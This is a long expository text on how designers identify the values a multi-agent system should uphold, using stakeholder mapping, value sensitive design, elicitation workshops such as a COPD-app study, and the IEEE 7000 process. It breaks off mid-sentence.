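# Identifying the values a new multi-agent system should uphold, and comparing them with the values of the people it serves

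## What it means for a multi-agent system to uphold values

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act and interact under shared rules. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next, such as a piece of software, a robot or a person. In many of these systems, the software bids, books, replies or declines on a person's behalf, and its actions affect other people. Designers therefore have to decide which values, such as fairness, privacy or safety, a system should uphold, and people who join one have reason to ask whether its values resemble their own. Researchers use the word "value" for several different things, so both tasks require some definitions first.

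### Agents and norms

*Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) uses the example of a program that decides whether a phone should ring. Each phone has its own agent, which represents the phone's owner and chooses between two actions, ring or ignore. Its choice also affects the caller, who wants an answer, and people nearby, who may want quiet. All of them are stakeholders, the usual term for people who use a system (direct stakeholders) or feel its effects without using it (indirect stakeholders).

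A norm is a rule about what agents may, must or must not do. The phone agents might follow one norm to always ring for an urgent call and another to ignore calls during a meeting. If an urgent call comes in during a meeting, the agent has to break one of them, and the agents of the other people in the room may respond with a sanction, which signals disapproval. In the model that Agrawal and colleagues built, an agent adds up the reward it expects from following each applicable norm and picks the action with the higher total. It can then explain its choice by listing the norms behind it. Another person's agent checks that list against its own norms and withholds the sanction if it would have made the same choice.

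Agents can break norms but not physical limits. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car, which can run a red light but can't drive through a wall. Running the light is still prohibited after a car has done it.

Norms also differ from values. Given the facts, an agent has either complied with a norm or violated it, whereas it can promote a value a little, a lot or not at all. Sileno and Zurek (2026) formalize this difference in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*. In their model, norms define an acceptable region, which contains the actions open to the agent in each situation. Values determine the score of each action, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action in the region. The chosen action is a* = argmax v(s, a), where v(s, a) is the score of action a in situation s, and the pair (s, a) must lie in the acceptable region.

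The region may exclude the actions that would best serve a value, so that a rule works against its own purpose. It may also be empty. If both phone norms are strict, an urgent call during a meeting leaves the agent with no acceptable action. The norms don't determine which should give way, so somebody has to ask what each one is for.

### Values, value systems and preferences

A value is something that a person or group considers important across situations and that guides what they do. Much of the computing literature takes its account of values from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) describes values as desirable goals that vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values are abstract, so honesty applies to work, sport, politics and family, while a norm or an attitude usually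 concerns one kind of action or situation.

Schwartz derived ten basic values from people's biological needs, the demands of coordinating with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Security, for example, covers safety, harmony and the stability of society, relationships and the self. Benevolence is care for the welfare of people one sees often. Self-direction is independent thought and action. Schwartz cites supporting analyses from 210 samples in 67 countries.

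Almost any act serves some values and works against others. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition and security while leaving a person with less pleasure and independence. Letting a phone ring for a sister's urgent call during a meeting serves benevolence, while keeping it silent serves conformity, the restraint of impulses that would upset other people. Schwartz (2022) adds in *Understanding values* that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions until two of them conflict. Asking people to list their values may therefore not be a reliable way to learn them.

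The relative importance of the values settles such conflicts. A value system is a set of values together with how much each matters to the person or group that holds them. Schwartz treats it as an ordering of values by importance. Computer scientists often use weights instead. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses weights that sum to one. It gives each course of action a score for every value, multiplies each score by the weight the person attaches to that value, and adds up the results.

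Suppose ringing scores 0.9 for benevolence and 0.2 for conformity, and silence scores 0.3 and 0.8. Someone who weights benevolence at 0.7 and conformity at 0.3 gets 0.69 for ringing and 0.45 for silence, and wants the phone to ring. Someone with the opposite weights gets 0.41 for ringing and 0.65 for silence, and wants it silent. The two people agree on every fact and on what both values mean. This calculation assumes that enough of one value can make up for a loss in another, which not everyone would accept for a value such as safety. Sileno and Zurek allow for assessments that give only a partial ordering, with some options left unranked against each other.

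A preference is a ranking of particular options. It may express a value but is not one, and we can't reliably infer people's values from their preferences. A survey respondent who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the most important national goal is probably tolerant of other people's opinions. But Schwartz points out that the same answer could come from an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government.

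Software can follow a person's past decisions and still miss the values behind them. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, imagine a digital assistant that answers a lecturer's e-mail. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The lecturer has turned down such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal. The lecturer would have said yes, because in a case this serious they put care for the student above consistency.

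Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how often AI researchers use preferences in place of values. They started from four heavily cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Value alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour or rules satisfy a given value system. Two annotators then answered a list of questions about each paper. Of the 94 papers, 82% used preferences in place of values and 79% neither defined nor described values, yet 90% treated values as measurable. Most (91%) also named no specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

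These percentages are less reliable than they look. The annotators agreed on whether a paper defined values only 75.1% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, averaged just 0.22 on that question. Agreement on preferences versus principles was better, at 85.5%. The starting papers also skew the sample towards preferences, since training on human feedback largely means collecting people's choices between outputs. Hegemann and colleagues note that the figures describe this sample and not every approach to alignment. Still, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a separate review of 172 articles, found a similar problem with the term "value alignment" itself, whose definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

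Preferences are attractive because researchers can observe them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the view that usually follows, that a system serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences, and argues against treating preferences as basic in this way. The practical objection for a multi-agent system is that combined rankings do not show whether people disagree about what matters or only about which option would achieve it.

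### Two questions, and three things a "system's values" can mean

In *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, Osman and d'Inverno (2023) write that someone who wants to join an organisation and do well there needs to understand the values it operates by and how they relate to their own. They add that the designer of a new multi-agent system will want to work with all its stakeholders to identify the values it should uphold.

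Osman and d'Inverno expect that a person whose values clash badly enough with those of the collective may leave and look for a better match. Others have to stay and act within a system whose values they recognise but do not share. Sileno and Zurek likewise distinguish adapting to collective norms from endorsing them, so a newcomer's obedience to the norms is poor evidence that they agree with them.

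However, the newcomer and the designer may be talking about different things. Philosophers of technology distinguish between the values designers intend a system to serve, the values it embodies, and the values its operation realises in practice. A system embodies a value if its designers made it to serve that value and it does so when everyone uses it properly.

A badly designed pacemaker shows the first gap. Its makers intended it to improve the patient's well-being, but it fails to do so and therefore does not embody that value. The phones show the second gap. Suppose the designers want quiet meetings and write a rule that silences every call except urgent ones. As long as callers are honest about urgency, the rule works, and the system embodies consideration for the people in the room. If callers learn to mark every call as urgent, phones ring during meetings, and the system no longer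 realises that value, although it still embodies it.

These failures need different repairs. When people misuse a sound design, changing how they use it may be enough. When the design itself falls short, somebody has to rebuild part of it. When running the system causes a harm nobody foresaw, the designers may have to add a value to their original list.

There is disagreement about whether intention should count at all. A recommender system might steadily push its users into echo chambers although nobody meant it to. Under the definition above, the system does not embody that harm, which seems too generous. But without the requirement of intention, a bread knife would embody killing, since people can kill with it. A middle position keeps the definition but holds that designers who learn of a systematic harm then have a duty to redesign the system.

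The dispute hardly matters to a newcomer, because the echo chamber is there either way. Newcomers are better off looking at a system's effects as well as its rules. Designers cannot observe those effects before launch, and even afterwards a single bad outcome proves little. For example, one crash in freak conditions does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe.

### Why many agents make the question harder

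Each agent in a multi-agent system may serve a different person. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes open systems in which software agents, typically acting for humans, try to reach agreements that everyone involved can accept, although their users may weigh the same moral values differently. An agent can therefore match its own user's priorities perfectly and still act in ways that the other users object to.

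In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) place values at a micro level, where an agent's decisions follow one individual's priorities, and a macro level, where values shape the norms that govern everyone. Their example is a city's land-use plan. Planners, developers, advocacy groups and residents disagree about the environment, economic growth and social equity, so aligning a system with any one group would not resolve the conflict. They conclude that multi-agent systems are the right framework for studying value alignment in general. This is a position paper, and it relies on examples like this one rather than an experiment.

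Rules, like agents, can embody values. The Dutch rule that cars keep to the right serves road safety whatever individual drivers care about. A system can embody a value even if some of its parts do not, provided that following the rules brings the value about. Osman and d'Inverno observe that researchers have mostly judged a multi-agent system's alignment by its norms. If a set of norms leads to outcomes that fit a value system better, they count the system as better aligned. This approach gives designers something definite to work on, but it can miss agents that break the norms or learn new ones.

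Agents can develop norms very different from any a designer would have written. In a simulated society where each agent gave equal weight to everyone's payoff, Agrawal and colleagues let their phone agents evolve norms over 10,000 time steps. Agents that could not explain their choices settled on fairly cautious norms, such as ringing for urgent calls and for callers the owner knows. Among agents that exchanged explanations, a single broad norm of always ringing became dominant. By the study's measure, affected agents perceived 88.8% of actions as complying with norms when agents exchanged explanations, compared with 55.7% without explanations and 27.1% under a fixed set of norms.

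The outcome was still bad for some phone owners some of the time, such as when a stranger called about nothing urgent. The "always ring" behaviour came from the payoffs that the researchers assigned to callers, owners and neighbours, and from the decision to weigh them equally. Nobody had written it into the system. Someone who inspected only the agents' starting rules would have missed the value judgement in the payoffs and their weighting.

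### Value inference and the step it leaves out

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide the work of finding out what stakeholders value into three steps:

- **Value identification:** which values are relevant in this setting?
- **Value system estimation:** how does each stakeholder rank them?
- **Aggregation:** which value system, or which few, could represent the group?

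The evidence for people's values is what they do and the reasons they give for it. Liscio and colleagues are wary of only asking people to rank values, because the answers are often incomplete and hypothetical. They are also wary of relying on machine learning alone, because values are often implicit and may not show in behaviour. They want software agents that help people reflect on their own values and deliberate with others. People's priorities can also depend on the situation. For example, a person who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic.

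Mistakes in one step carry over into the next. In an imagined consultation on COVID-19 rules, a participant named Amber appears to have a value system very different from the group's. The list of values may omit something she cares about, the software may have misread her behaviour, or the method of combining everyone's priorities may need revising. Amber may also really differ from the rest. Her agent has to go back through the steps with her to find out. The proposal is a research agenda, and Liscio and colleagues did not test the full sequence.

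The three steps of value inference do not cover value learning, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out. Value learning means working out from people's judgements and examples how well a given decision accords with a value. It produces a grounding, which is the concrete meaning of a value in one setting, stated so that a system can check it. In a mutual-aid app, for instance, fairness might mean that no member asks for much more help than they give. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) describes grounding as a key aspect that is often overlooked, and Osman and d'Inverno object that existing methods for identifying values typically stop at labels such as "fairness".

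How much this omission matters depends on whether people who share a label also share its meaning. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in the same society understand each value in nearly the same way and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. They cite medicine as a field with such a consensus. Tzeng and Dignum describe a contrasting case in which one person defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs and prosperity to the community, while another opposes it because pollution harms the community. Both appeal to the same value, and if they gave it the same weight, a method that only ranked labels would show them as agreeing.

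## Deciding who the stakeholders are

A designer will discover the dispute over the polluting factory only by asking both people about it. A designer who talks only to the factory's workers may conclude that everyone agrees on what is good for the community. Designers therefore have to decide whom to ask before they can identify any values.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Value sensitive design is a framework for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. It has been in development since the mid-1990s and is arguably the most widely used approach of its kind. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) divides the work into three investigations, which designers repeat as a project develops. In the conceptual investigation, designers identify the stakeholders, consider how the system could benefit or harm them, and define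 the relevant values. In the empirical investigation, they study the people involved and their surroundings, for example through interviews. In the technical investigation, they examine how particular features support or hinder those values.

One project they describe studied live displays of a nearby outdoor scene for people who work in windowless offices. The office workers are direct stakeholders, and the people shown walking through the scene are indirect stakeholders. The researchers found that the display might benefit the workers physiologically while reducing the privacy and security of the people outside, especially women. A usability test in the office would not have revealed the risk to the people outside.

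"Direct" and "indirect" describe roles, so one person can be both kinds of stakeholder. An urban planner who uses a simulation to evaluate transport plans is a direct stakeholder, and also an indirect one if they live in the area. Roles can also change. *Methods*, a chapter of a University of Washington teaching text, uses the example of a health record that doctors can open but patients cannot. A doctor who falls ill becomes an indirect stakeholder, and patients become direct stakeholders if the designers give them access.

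Designers may need to ask the same person about each role separately. In a study of phone apps that let parents monitor teenagers, participants first imagined being a parent who uses the app, and then being the parent of a teenager whose friend's parent uses it.

### A stakeholder map for a travel recommender

In *Collab-REC*, Banerjee, Satish and colleagues (2025) built a multi-agent system that suggests cities to visit. Its three agents, called Personalization, Popularity and Sustainability, each run on a large language model, which is software trained to read and write ordinary language. Each agent proposes cities from its own perspective, and a moderator that does not use a language model merges and refines the proposals. The system is meant to counteract recommenders' tendency to favour places that are already popular.

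Such suggestions affect more people than the travellers who ask for them. Müllner, Schreuer and colleagues (2025), in *Multistakeholder fairness in tourism*, note that recommenders can redirect the flow of tourists and contribute to overcrowding, pollution and unaffordable housing. A simple map for a system like Collab-REC might look like this:

| Stakeholder | Role | What is at stake | Agent that represents them |
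|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers | Direct | Suggestions that suit them | Personalization |
| Hosts and other local businesses | Direct if they manage a listing, otherwise indirect | Visibility and income | None of their own |
| Residents | Indirect | Rents, crowding and daily life | None of their own |
| Natural environment | Indirect | Emissions and damage to places | Sustainability |
| Platform | Direct | Commissions | None, but it controls the agents' instructions |

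Only the Personalization agent clearly represents a group of people. Popularity is a property of cities, and an agent that considers it could help businesses in famous or little-known ones, depending on its instructions. The Sustainability agent may help residents when what is good for the environment is also good for them. But a low-emission train trip to an overcrowded city could score well on sustainability and still make life harder for tenants there.

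The map also leaves out people who become stakeholders only if the system succeeds. One proposal in the tourism literature would relieve crowded destinations by spreading visitors across rural areas. A recommender that did this would affect rural residents, who might welcome the income or dislike the traffic, but no agent in the system would represent them either.

*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes assigning agents to groups of stakeholders instead. Its framework has at least one agent each for users, for providers such as hotels, and for third parties such as local communities. Designers can split a group whose members want different things, for example a tenant who wants fewer visitors and a neighbour whose café job depends on them.

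Giving residents an agent helps them only if its objective matches what they want. Forster and colleagues argue that the developers of earlier systems took this match for granted. In both Collab-REC and a tutoring system with agents for students, parents and institutions, developers wrote the agents' objectives as fixed policies, which assumes that people's values can be stated cleanly in advance. Forster and colleagues write that how to elicit those values, check them with the people concerned and revise them "remains underexplored".

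Their own framework addresses only part of this problem, and they have not yet tested it. Travellers can refine their requests in conversation with an agent. Everyone else's values come from earlier research, surveys, interviews or joint design sessions, so residents have no comparable way to correct their agent while the system is running. To save computation, the system may also skip an agent when recent recommendations have met its objectives. If the residents' agent measured only how evenly visitors spread across cities, the system could keep skipping it while rents rose.

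Some evidence suggests that the computing literature on tourism has this gap more generally. Müllner and colleagues reviewed 24 papers from tourism management and 20 from computer science. The tourism researchers often tried to find out what particular groups needed, including through collaborative planning, whereas the computer scientists relied heavily on a few measurable criteria of fairness. Some of the computing papers included user studies, and one found that users were sensitive to the needs of other stakeholders, but travellers' concern for residents is a poor substitute for asking residents what they need. The review covers only 44 papers from a single database search, so it is better evidence of a difference in approach than of how common each approach is.

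### Where the list ends

The stakeholder map could easily grow to include airport workers, taxpayers who fund the roads, and people in the next town. Researchers in value sensitive design acknowledge that, in theory, every person on Earth could be an indirect stakeholder.

In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) argue that value sensitive design defines stakeholders both too broadly and too narrowly. In their reading, a person is a stakeholder if and only if they interact with the system or it affects them, and designers should value the perspectives of all stakeholders and nobody else. They imagine software that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a convicted defendant will reoffend. The definition includes the judges, but it also includes the owner of a for-profit prison, who earns more if the software overestimates the risk. It might exclude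 a legislator, even though legislators are elected to make policy on such matters.

One could reply that the software does affect legislators, because unhappy voters may vote them out. Ajmani and colleagues therefore imagine a legitimately elected alien legislator who lives light years away and cannot be affected by anything on Earth. The definition still excludes this legislator, so it gives no weight to legitimate authority.

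Their first remedy is to count only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner, to whom the system owes nothing beyond what it owes everyone. This remedy works less well for the legislator, since having authority over a system is different from being owed something by it. A second remedy gives priority to marginalised communities, so a previously convicted person from a minority group would come before the prison owner. They also discuss a scheme from organisational research that ranks stakeholders by legitimacy, power and urgency. Ranking by power may help a company survive, but in the travel example it would favour the platform over the tenants.

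The objection is weaker if being on the list does not guarantee influence. Designers have a good reason to keep the prison owner on the list, because they should know who profits from the software's errors. They can decide separately whether to act on the owner's values. Friedman and colleagues ask designers to justify including the groups the system is likely to affect most strongly, and say the reasons for leaving others out can be equally important.

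They also offer a rule for shortening the list. Designers first name as many indirect groups as they can, then give priority to groups that the system affects strongly, particularly where a moral issue is involved, and to large groups that it affects somewhat. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026) recommends much the same rule. For the travel recommender, designers would keep both tenants who could lose their homes and the wider population of a crowded city, but drop an occasional visitor who finds a favourite café full.

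This makes the task manageable, but designers have to estimate how strongly a system affects people before speaking to them. Friedman and colleagues therefore treat the first list as provisional and recommend checking it empirically. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* adds that, for services tied to a location, indirect stakeholders mostly emerge through encounters in shared physical spaces. A designer who knows a town only from its data could easily miss some of them.

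### Who gets invited and who cannot come

Even with a good list of stakeholders, designers still choose whom to invite. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. When asked who decides which stakeholders to involve, 44% of survey respondents named the developer team, 35% named senior executives, 35% named the legal team, and only 14% named someone responsible for ethics.

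The choice of participants can influence which values a project finds. Winkler, in *Value Sensitive Design and Agile Development*, asked 264 people from the mailing list of a business university in Vienna to rate 48 values for a navigation app. Reliability, usability and efficiency were among the five that averaged above 6 out of 7, while health, dignity and justice averaged below 4. Winkler suggests that the participants' background in economics may explain this. The study had no comparison group, though, and many participants were confused about what values such as health had to do with navigation, so the question may instead explain the ratings.

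Even people who are invited may not feel free to speak. Friedman and colleagues mention assembly-line workers, who have little control over the systems they work with and may face risks if they criticise them. They advise designers to minimise the risks of participating. They also suggest that a project state openly which values it supports, which can help justify giving weight to less powerful groups. A similar imbalance can arise among software agents. Forster and colleagues cite research in which groups of language-model agents favoured whichever agent went first or was more articulate. An agent acting for tenants may therefore still have less influence than the others.

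Some stakeholders cannot take part, including future residents, very young children, and the rivers and animals that *Methods* also counts as stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues recommend that advocates represent people who cannot take part. The choice of advocate matters because an advocate's interests may differ from those of the person represented, as a parent's do from a teenager's when the product is a monitoring app. Researchers who studied these apps interviewed both parents and teenagers, and identified conditions under which the app should not collect certain data about teenagers or pass it to their parents.

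Advocates can also replace people who could have spoken for themselves. Winkler notes that agile development, which builds software in short cycles, is supposed to involve stakeholders throughout, but that companies often use on-site representatives instead. Companies have some reason to do this, since researchers regard having to identify every stakeholder as a major obstacle to using value-oriented methods in industry.

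Designers can reduce their own influence over the list of stakeholders by asking participants who is missing. Value sensitive design now includes a kit of tokens that helps people map the relationships between groups and notice which groups a project has excluded. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) calls on designers to include representatives who are critical of the system and organisations that can speak for minorities. The stakeholders it lists for an online medical service include students who might seek sick leave on exam days, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors who have not yet built a reputation. A list of likely customers would probably have omitted most of them.

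Critics also need some power over the outcome. The value dams method, from value sensitive design, removes any design option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to. Projects have used a threshold of about 7–10%, although the right figure is an open question. The method protects a minority only if enough of its members take part. If tenants make up 5% of the participants, all of them could strongly object to a feature without reaching the threshold.

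### How often AI projects involve the people they affect

The survey by Kallina and colleagues suggests that most projects do not get far enough to face these problems. Respondents answered most questions about one system they had worked on. Typical end users took part in 58% of cases. 32% of respondents said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. The figures for non-users imply that about two-thirds or more of the teams whose systems affected non-users consulted none of them.

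Teams were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it. This result is weak evidence for non-users and the public, since only about 14 respondents had involved non-users and about five had involved the public. Most respondents came from a paid research platform that could not select AI practitioners directly, so the researchers relied on screening questions. The ten interviewees had volunteered and seemed unusually interested in stakeholder involvement, so their accounts may give a more favourable picture than typical practice would.

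Outside stakeholders also tend to become involved late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), and eight of the ten interviewees said most work with outside stakeholders happened in the later stages. None described setting the system's objective with its intended users or with affected non-users. Nearly all said management or a client had imposed the objective, and only three mentioned asking outsiders whether it was worth pursuing. Academic projects seem to have a similar problem. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles on software developed with outside stakeholders, and in most of them the stakeholders had no influence over the core objectives.

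Residents who test a prototype of a travel recommender might learn how it presents their town and suggest changes. By then, however, its developers would usually have decided what each agent should pursue.

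## Eliciting values in interviews, workshops and scenarios

Even when designers consult residents early enough, asking them directly what they value tends to produce answers that are little help in design. Researchers have therefore developed indirect ways to elicit values, or get people to express them. Most involve showing people something concrete, such as a photograph, a story or a proposed action, and asking them to explain their reaction.

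### Why direct questions work badly

People's priorities can change with the situation, so a general ranking of values is of limited use to a designer. *Elicitation of situated values* (Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an elderly person who values privacy but might give some of it up to be safer at home. A designer who knew that this person ranks privacy first would still not know whether the person wants a fall detector in the bedroom. Designers need to know people's situated values, meaning their values as they apply in a particular real-life context.

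People also struggle to foresee how an unfamiliar technology will affect them, and designers can overlook some effects too. One of the researchers was working on a system that detects falls in nursing homes. To protect residents' privacy, it showed carers and relatives a virtual model of the room instead of camera images. The designers had not considered the moral burden on the people who could now check on a resident at any time.

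A value-oriented interview starts from a person's judgement about something specific. The interviewer asks what the person would find acceptable, then why, and follows up on anything unexpected. Pommeranz and colleagues give the example of someone who says it is important to be allowed to work at home. Asked why, she says it lets her decide where to work. Further questions reveal that she wants to govern herself, which the interviewer can recognise as autonomy, although she never uses the word.

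Such interviews take a lot of time, and participants never hear each other's views. Group discussions help with both problems. They often use value scenarios, which are short stories about a technology in use, including its long-term effects and its effects on people who never use it. For the travel recommender, a scenario might describe a tenant whose landlord switches to holiday lets after the system makes the neighbourhood popular. Participants can say what they think of the landlord, the platform and the recommendation without first naming a value.

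Standard methods for planning software are of limited help. In Tropos, a method for developing agent-based software, designers begin by identifying the stakeholders and their goals. Pommeranz and colleagues object that it gives little guidance on eliciting those goals. Tropos also has no separate concept for values. A designer could enter privacy as a "soft-goal", a goal with no clear test for whether the system has met it, but this would lose part of its meaning, because violating a value can be wrong in itself, unlike missing a goal.

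### Recording values in everyday life

Another way to supply context is to have people notice their values in daily life. Pommeranz and colleagues tried this in an exploratory study with six people aged 24 to 53, who had different jobs and family situations. Over a week, each took at least ten photographs of things that mattered to them, half at work and half in their free time. They uploaded these and tagged them with values. The researchers deliberately didn't define "value" or provide a list to choose from.

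The day before their interviews, the participants also filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures Schwartz's ten basic values. Respondents read descriptions of imaginary people, such as a man who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and say how similar they are to each one. In the interview, participants went through their photographs and explained why they had taken them. The researchers then matched the tags and statements to Schwartz's values, for example counting "fun" as hedonism and "freedom" as self-direction.

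Most of the values the questionnaire identified also appeared in the tags and interviews. The main exception was universalism, concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. Four participants scored highly on it, but only one even hinted at it when discussing the photographs. People may claim more universalism on a questionnaire than they practise. Photographs of one's own week are also unlikely to show strangers, so the method may miss the values that would lead a user to care about a system's indirect stakeholders.

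The questionnaire also missed values that emerged through the other methods. A senior manager talked at length about results, recognition and pride, yet achievement was not among his important values on the questionnaire. For another participant, the questionnaire identified only two values, while her interview and tags also suggested organisation, efficiency, health and challenge. In contrast, a man who had recently started a business scored highly on power, which appeared in neither his tags nor his interview. The study had no independent measure of what these people valued, so it cannot show which method was right.

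The interviews gave the most detail about what a value meant to someone. The senior manager had photographed a traffic jam, and explained that sitting alone in the car with music was a welcome chance to relax in a busy working life. Few designers would have guessed this from the picture. Tags were less informative, since a photo of a laptop on a dinner table tagged "calm" could mean several things. Two participants wrote whole sentences instead of value words, and four of the six found the questionnaire difficult.

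None of the methods revealed much about trade-offs. One participant mentioned giving up a job with a 20-minute commute for work he would enjoy more, but few others volunteered anything similar. Participants could easily describe what mattered to them but rarely reflected on how their values guided their behaviour. This is a problem for a designer whose agents will have to choose between values.

Pommeranz and colleagues concluded that people need help with reflection and a choice of ways to express themselves. They proposed a phone application for recording and reflecting on situations as they happen, and a website where stakeholders and designers would interpret the material together. They had built prototypes but had not tested a finished tool with users. They designed the tool for direct stakeholders, because people who will never use a system may see little reason to spend weeks reflecting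 on it, so even if it works, designers would need another way to reach the tenant in the travel example.

### From three stories to ten values

In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) describe a more structured method that their team developed at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They worked with Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease whose symptoms can suddenly flare up. The app calculates the probability of a flare-up from a 12-item questionnaire and measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. Its advice ranges from breathing techniques to contacting a healthcare professional immediately.

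This advice involves value judgements. If the app sends patients to a doctor whenever there is any doubt, it puts pressure on the healthcare system, but if it waits too long, patients may suffer. Medical data alone cannot determine the right threshold, so somebody has to choose it.

The team first held a focus group with a general practitioner (GP), a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients, who described their experiences and dilemmas. Responsibility was their main concern, so the team wrote three value scenarios about it, each showing a dilemma the app might create.

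They then tested the scenarios in a two-hour pilot workshop with three colleagues from their institute. For each scenario, a facilitator asked what the app should do and why, and which considerations mattered. Participants wrote down their thoughts for five minutes before anyone spoke, so that the more assertive ones would not steer the discussion. They also had a list of common healthcare values to consult.

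The scenarios prompted specific disagreements. One participant said "a COPD patient shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough". The group debated whether the app should recommend more visits for a smoker with severe symptoms than for a health-conscious non-smoker who might also like to see a doctor occasionally. One participant thought smokers had a right to keep their habit private and might hide it if they felt judged. Another replied that an app that ignored smoking would treat the symptoms but not their cause.

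From the transcripts and notes, the researchers identified ten values: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. The participants found it hard to name values and mostly gave examples and opinions, which the facilitator translated into value terms and checked with them where possible. The researchers categorised the rest afterwards. Another team might have divided the same discussion differently, for instance by merging sustainable healthcare with pressure on healthcare.

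### Treatment chips on a game board

A list of ten values is too general to determine when an app should send someone to a doctor. For the next stage, the team chose three of them: patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare. They used published research to break each one down into "contributors", which are measurable factors that help or harm the value. Pain and stress, for example, are contributors to well-being. This breakdown is a simple value hierarchy, which links a general value to more specific conditions.

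The researchers then recruited three health professionals from their own networks for a 2.5-hour workshop: a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse, and a rehabilitation doctor who also had COPD. Each participant picked the contributors they considered most relevant from a set of cards, with blank cards for anything missing, and narrowed their selection to three. The group then agreed on three to discuss and placed them along an arrow on a game board, ordered by importance and spaced to show how much more one mattered than the next.

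Each contributor had a five-point scale with a description of every level. Participants placed coloured poker chips on the levels to show which advice would be acceptable: green for care at home without medication, yellow for self-treatment with medication, and red for contacting a professional that day. A level could have more than one chip. Participants then considered whether combinations of contributors would change their decisions and whether there were exceptions.

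The group's most important addition was a card for shortness of breath. They explained that this is a frequent symptom of COPD, whereas pain is usually less relevant. For the new card, they borrowed the urgency scale, whose descriptions fitted well enough. The researchers had based the prepared cards on the literature but missed this obvious symptom. Ziegfeld and colleagues now recommend that experts in the field review the cards before a workshop.

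The group also chose therapy adherence, meaning how well a patient follows the prescribed treatment. The third choice is less clear, because Ziegfeld and colleagues list lifestyle but also write that the group left it out because it overlapped with adherence.

When contributors pointed to different advice, the group wanted the app to give the most cautious recommendation. If we number the options from 1 for home care to 3 for contacting a professional, the app's advice is the highest number any contributor points to. A patient who is breathing comfortably but not taking their medication could still get a recommendation to call a doctor. Under this rule, adding a contributor can make the advice more cautious but never less.

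The participants also agreed that a shortage of healthcare staff should not affect the app's advice, because a shortage should not limit a patient's care. Yet pressure on healthcare was one of the ten values from the first workshop, and one of the three that the researchers brought to this one. If the app ignores staff shortages and the most cautious advice takes priority, there is little to stop the app from sending many patients to the doctor, which the participant who mentioned coughs had wanted to avoid.

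The participants may have refused on moral grounds, because they believe a patient's needs come before the convenience of the system. But they also said that shortages of staff and medicine are uncommon in COPD care, and one remarked that cancer care would be entirely different. So they may have dismissed the factor because they did not expect it to arise, and could change their minds if it did. Ziegfeld and colleagues recommend that facilitators identify and record such assumptions. A designer could also ask participants whether their answer would be the same during a severe shortage.

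### What three participants can show

One person can show that a list is incomplete. The new card for shortness of breath was an improvement, whatever other professionals might have said. The workshops also show that people can complete the exercises in the time available and reach specific decisions. Ziegfeld and colleagues present the workshops mainly as a test of the method and the values as illustrations.

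Groups this small are much weaker evidence about what stakeholders in general want. If one in five patients strongly held a particular value, the chance that none of three randomly chosen patients did would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Agreement among three people is also unreliable. If half of all health professionals thought staff shortages should count, three chosen at random would still all reject the idea one time in eight.

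These figures understate the uncertainty, because the participants came from the researchers' own institute and networks and discussed their answers with each other. The two workshops also differed in their participants, materials and tasks, so we can't tell why pressure on healthcare mattered more in the first. Nobody repeated either workshop with a second group to see whether similar values and thresholds would emerge. The researchers call for replications with more representative participants and for comparisons with other methods.

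Designers can still use small workshops to discover considerations, then check with a larger group how widely people share them. Copying the positions of the chips directly into an app would be a mistake.

### A standard process built on ethical theories

Companies may want a procedure they can follow and document on every project. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, an international standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design, provides one. The engineering association IEEE first published it in 2021 as IEEE 7000. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain how it works in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the standard's working group, so their account is well informed but not independent.

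The process begins with a description of how people would use the system and in what setting. A specialist known as a Value Lead then guides the project team and a broad group of stakeholder representatives through three questions. Each comes from a different ethical theory:

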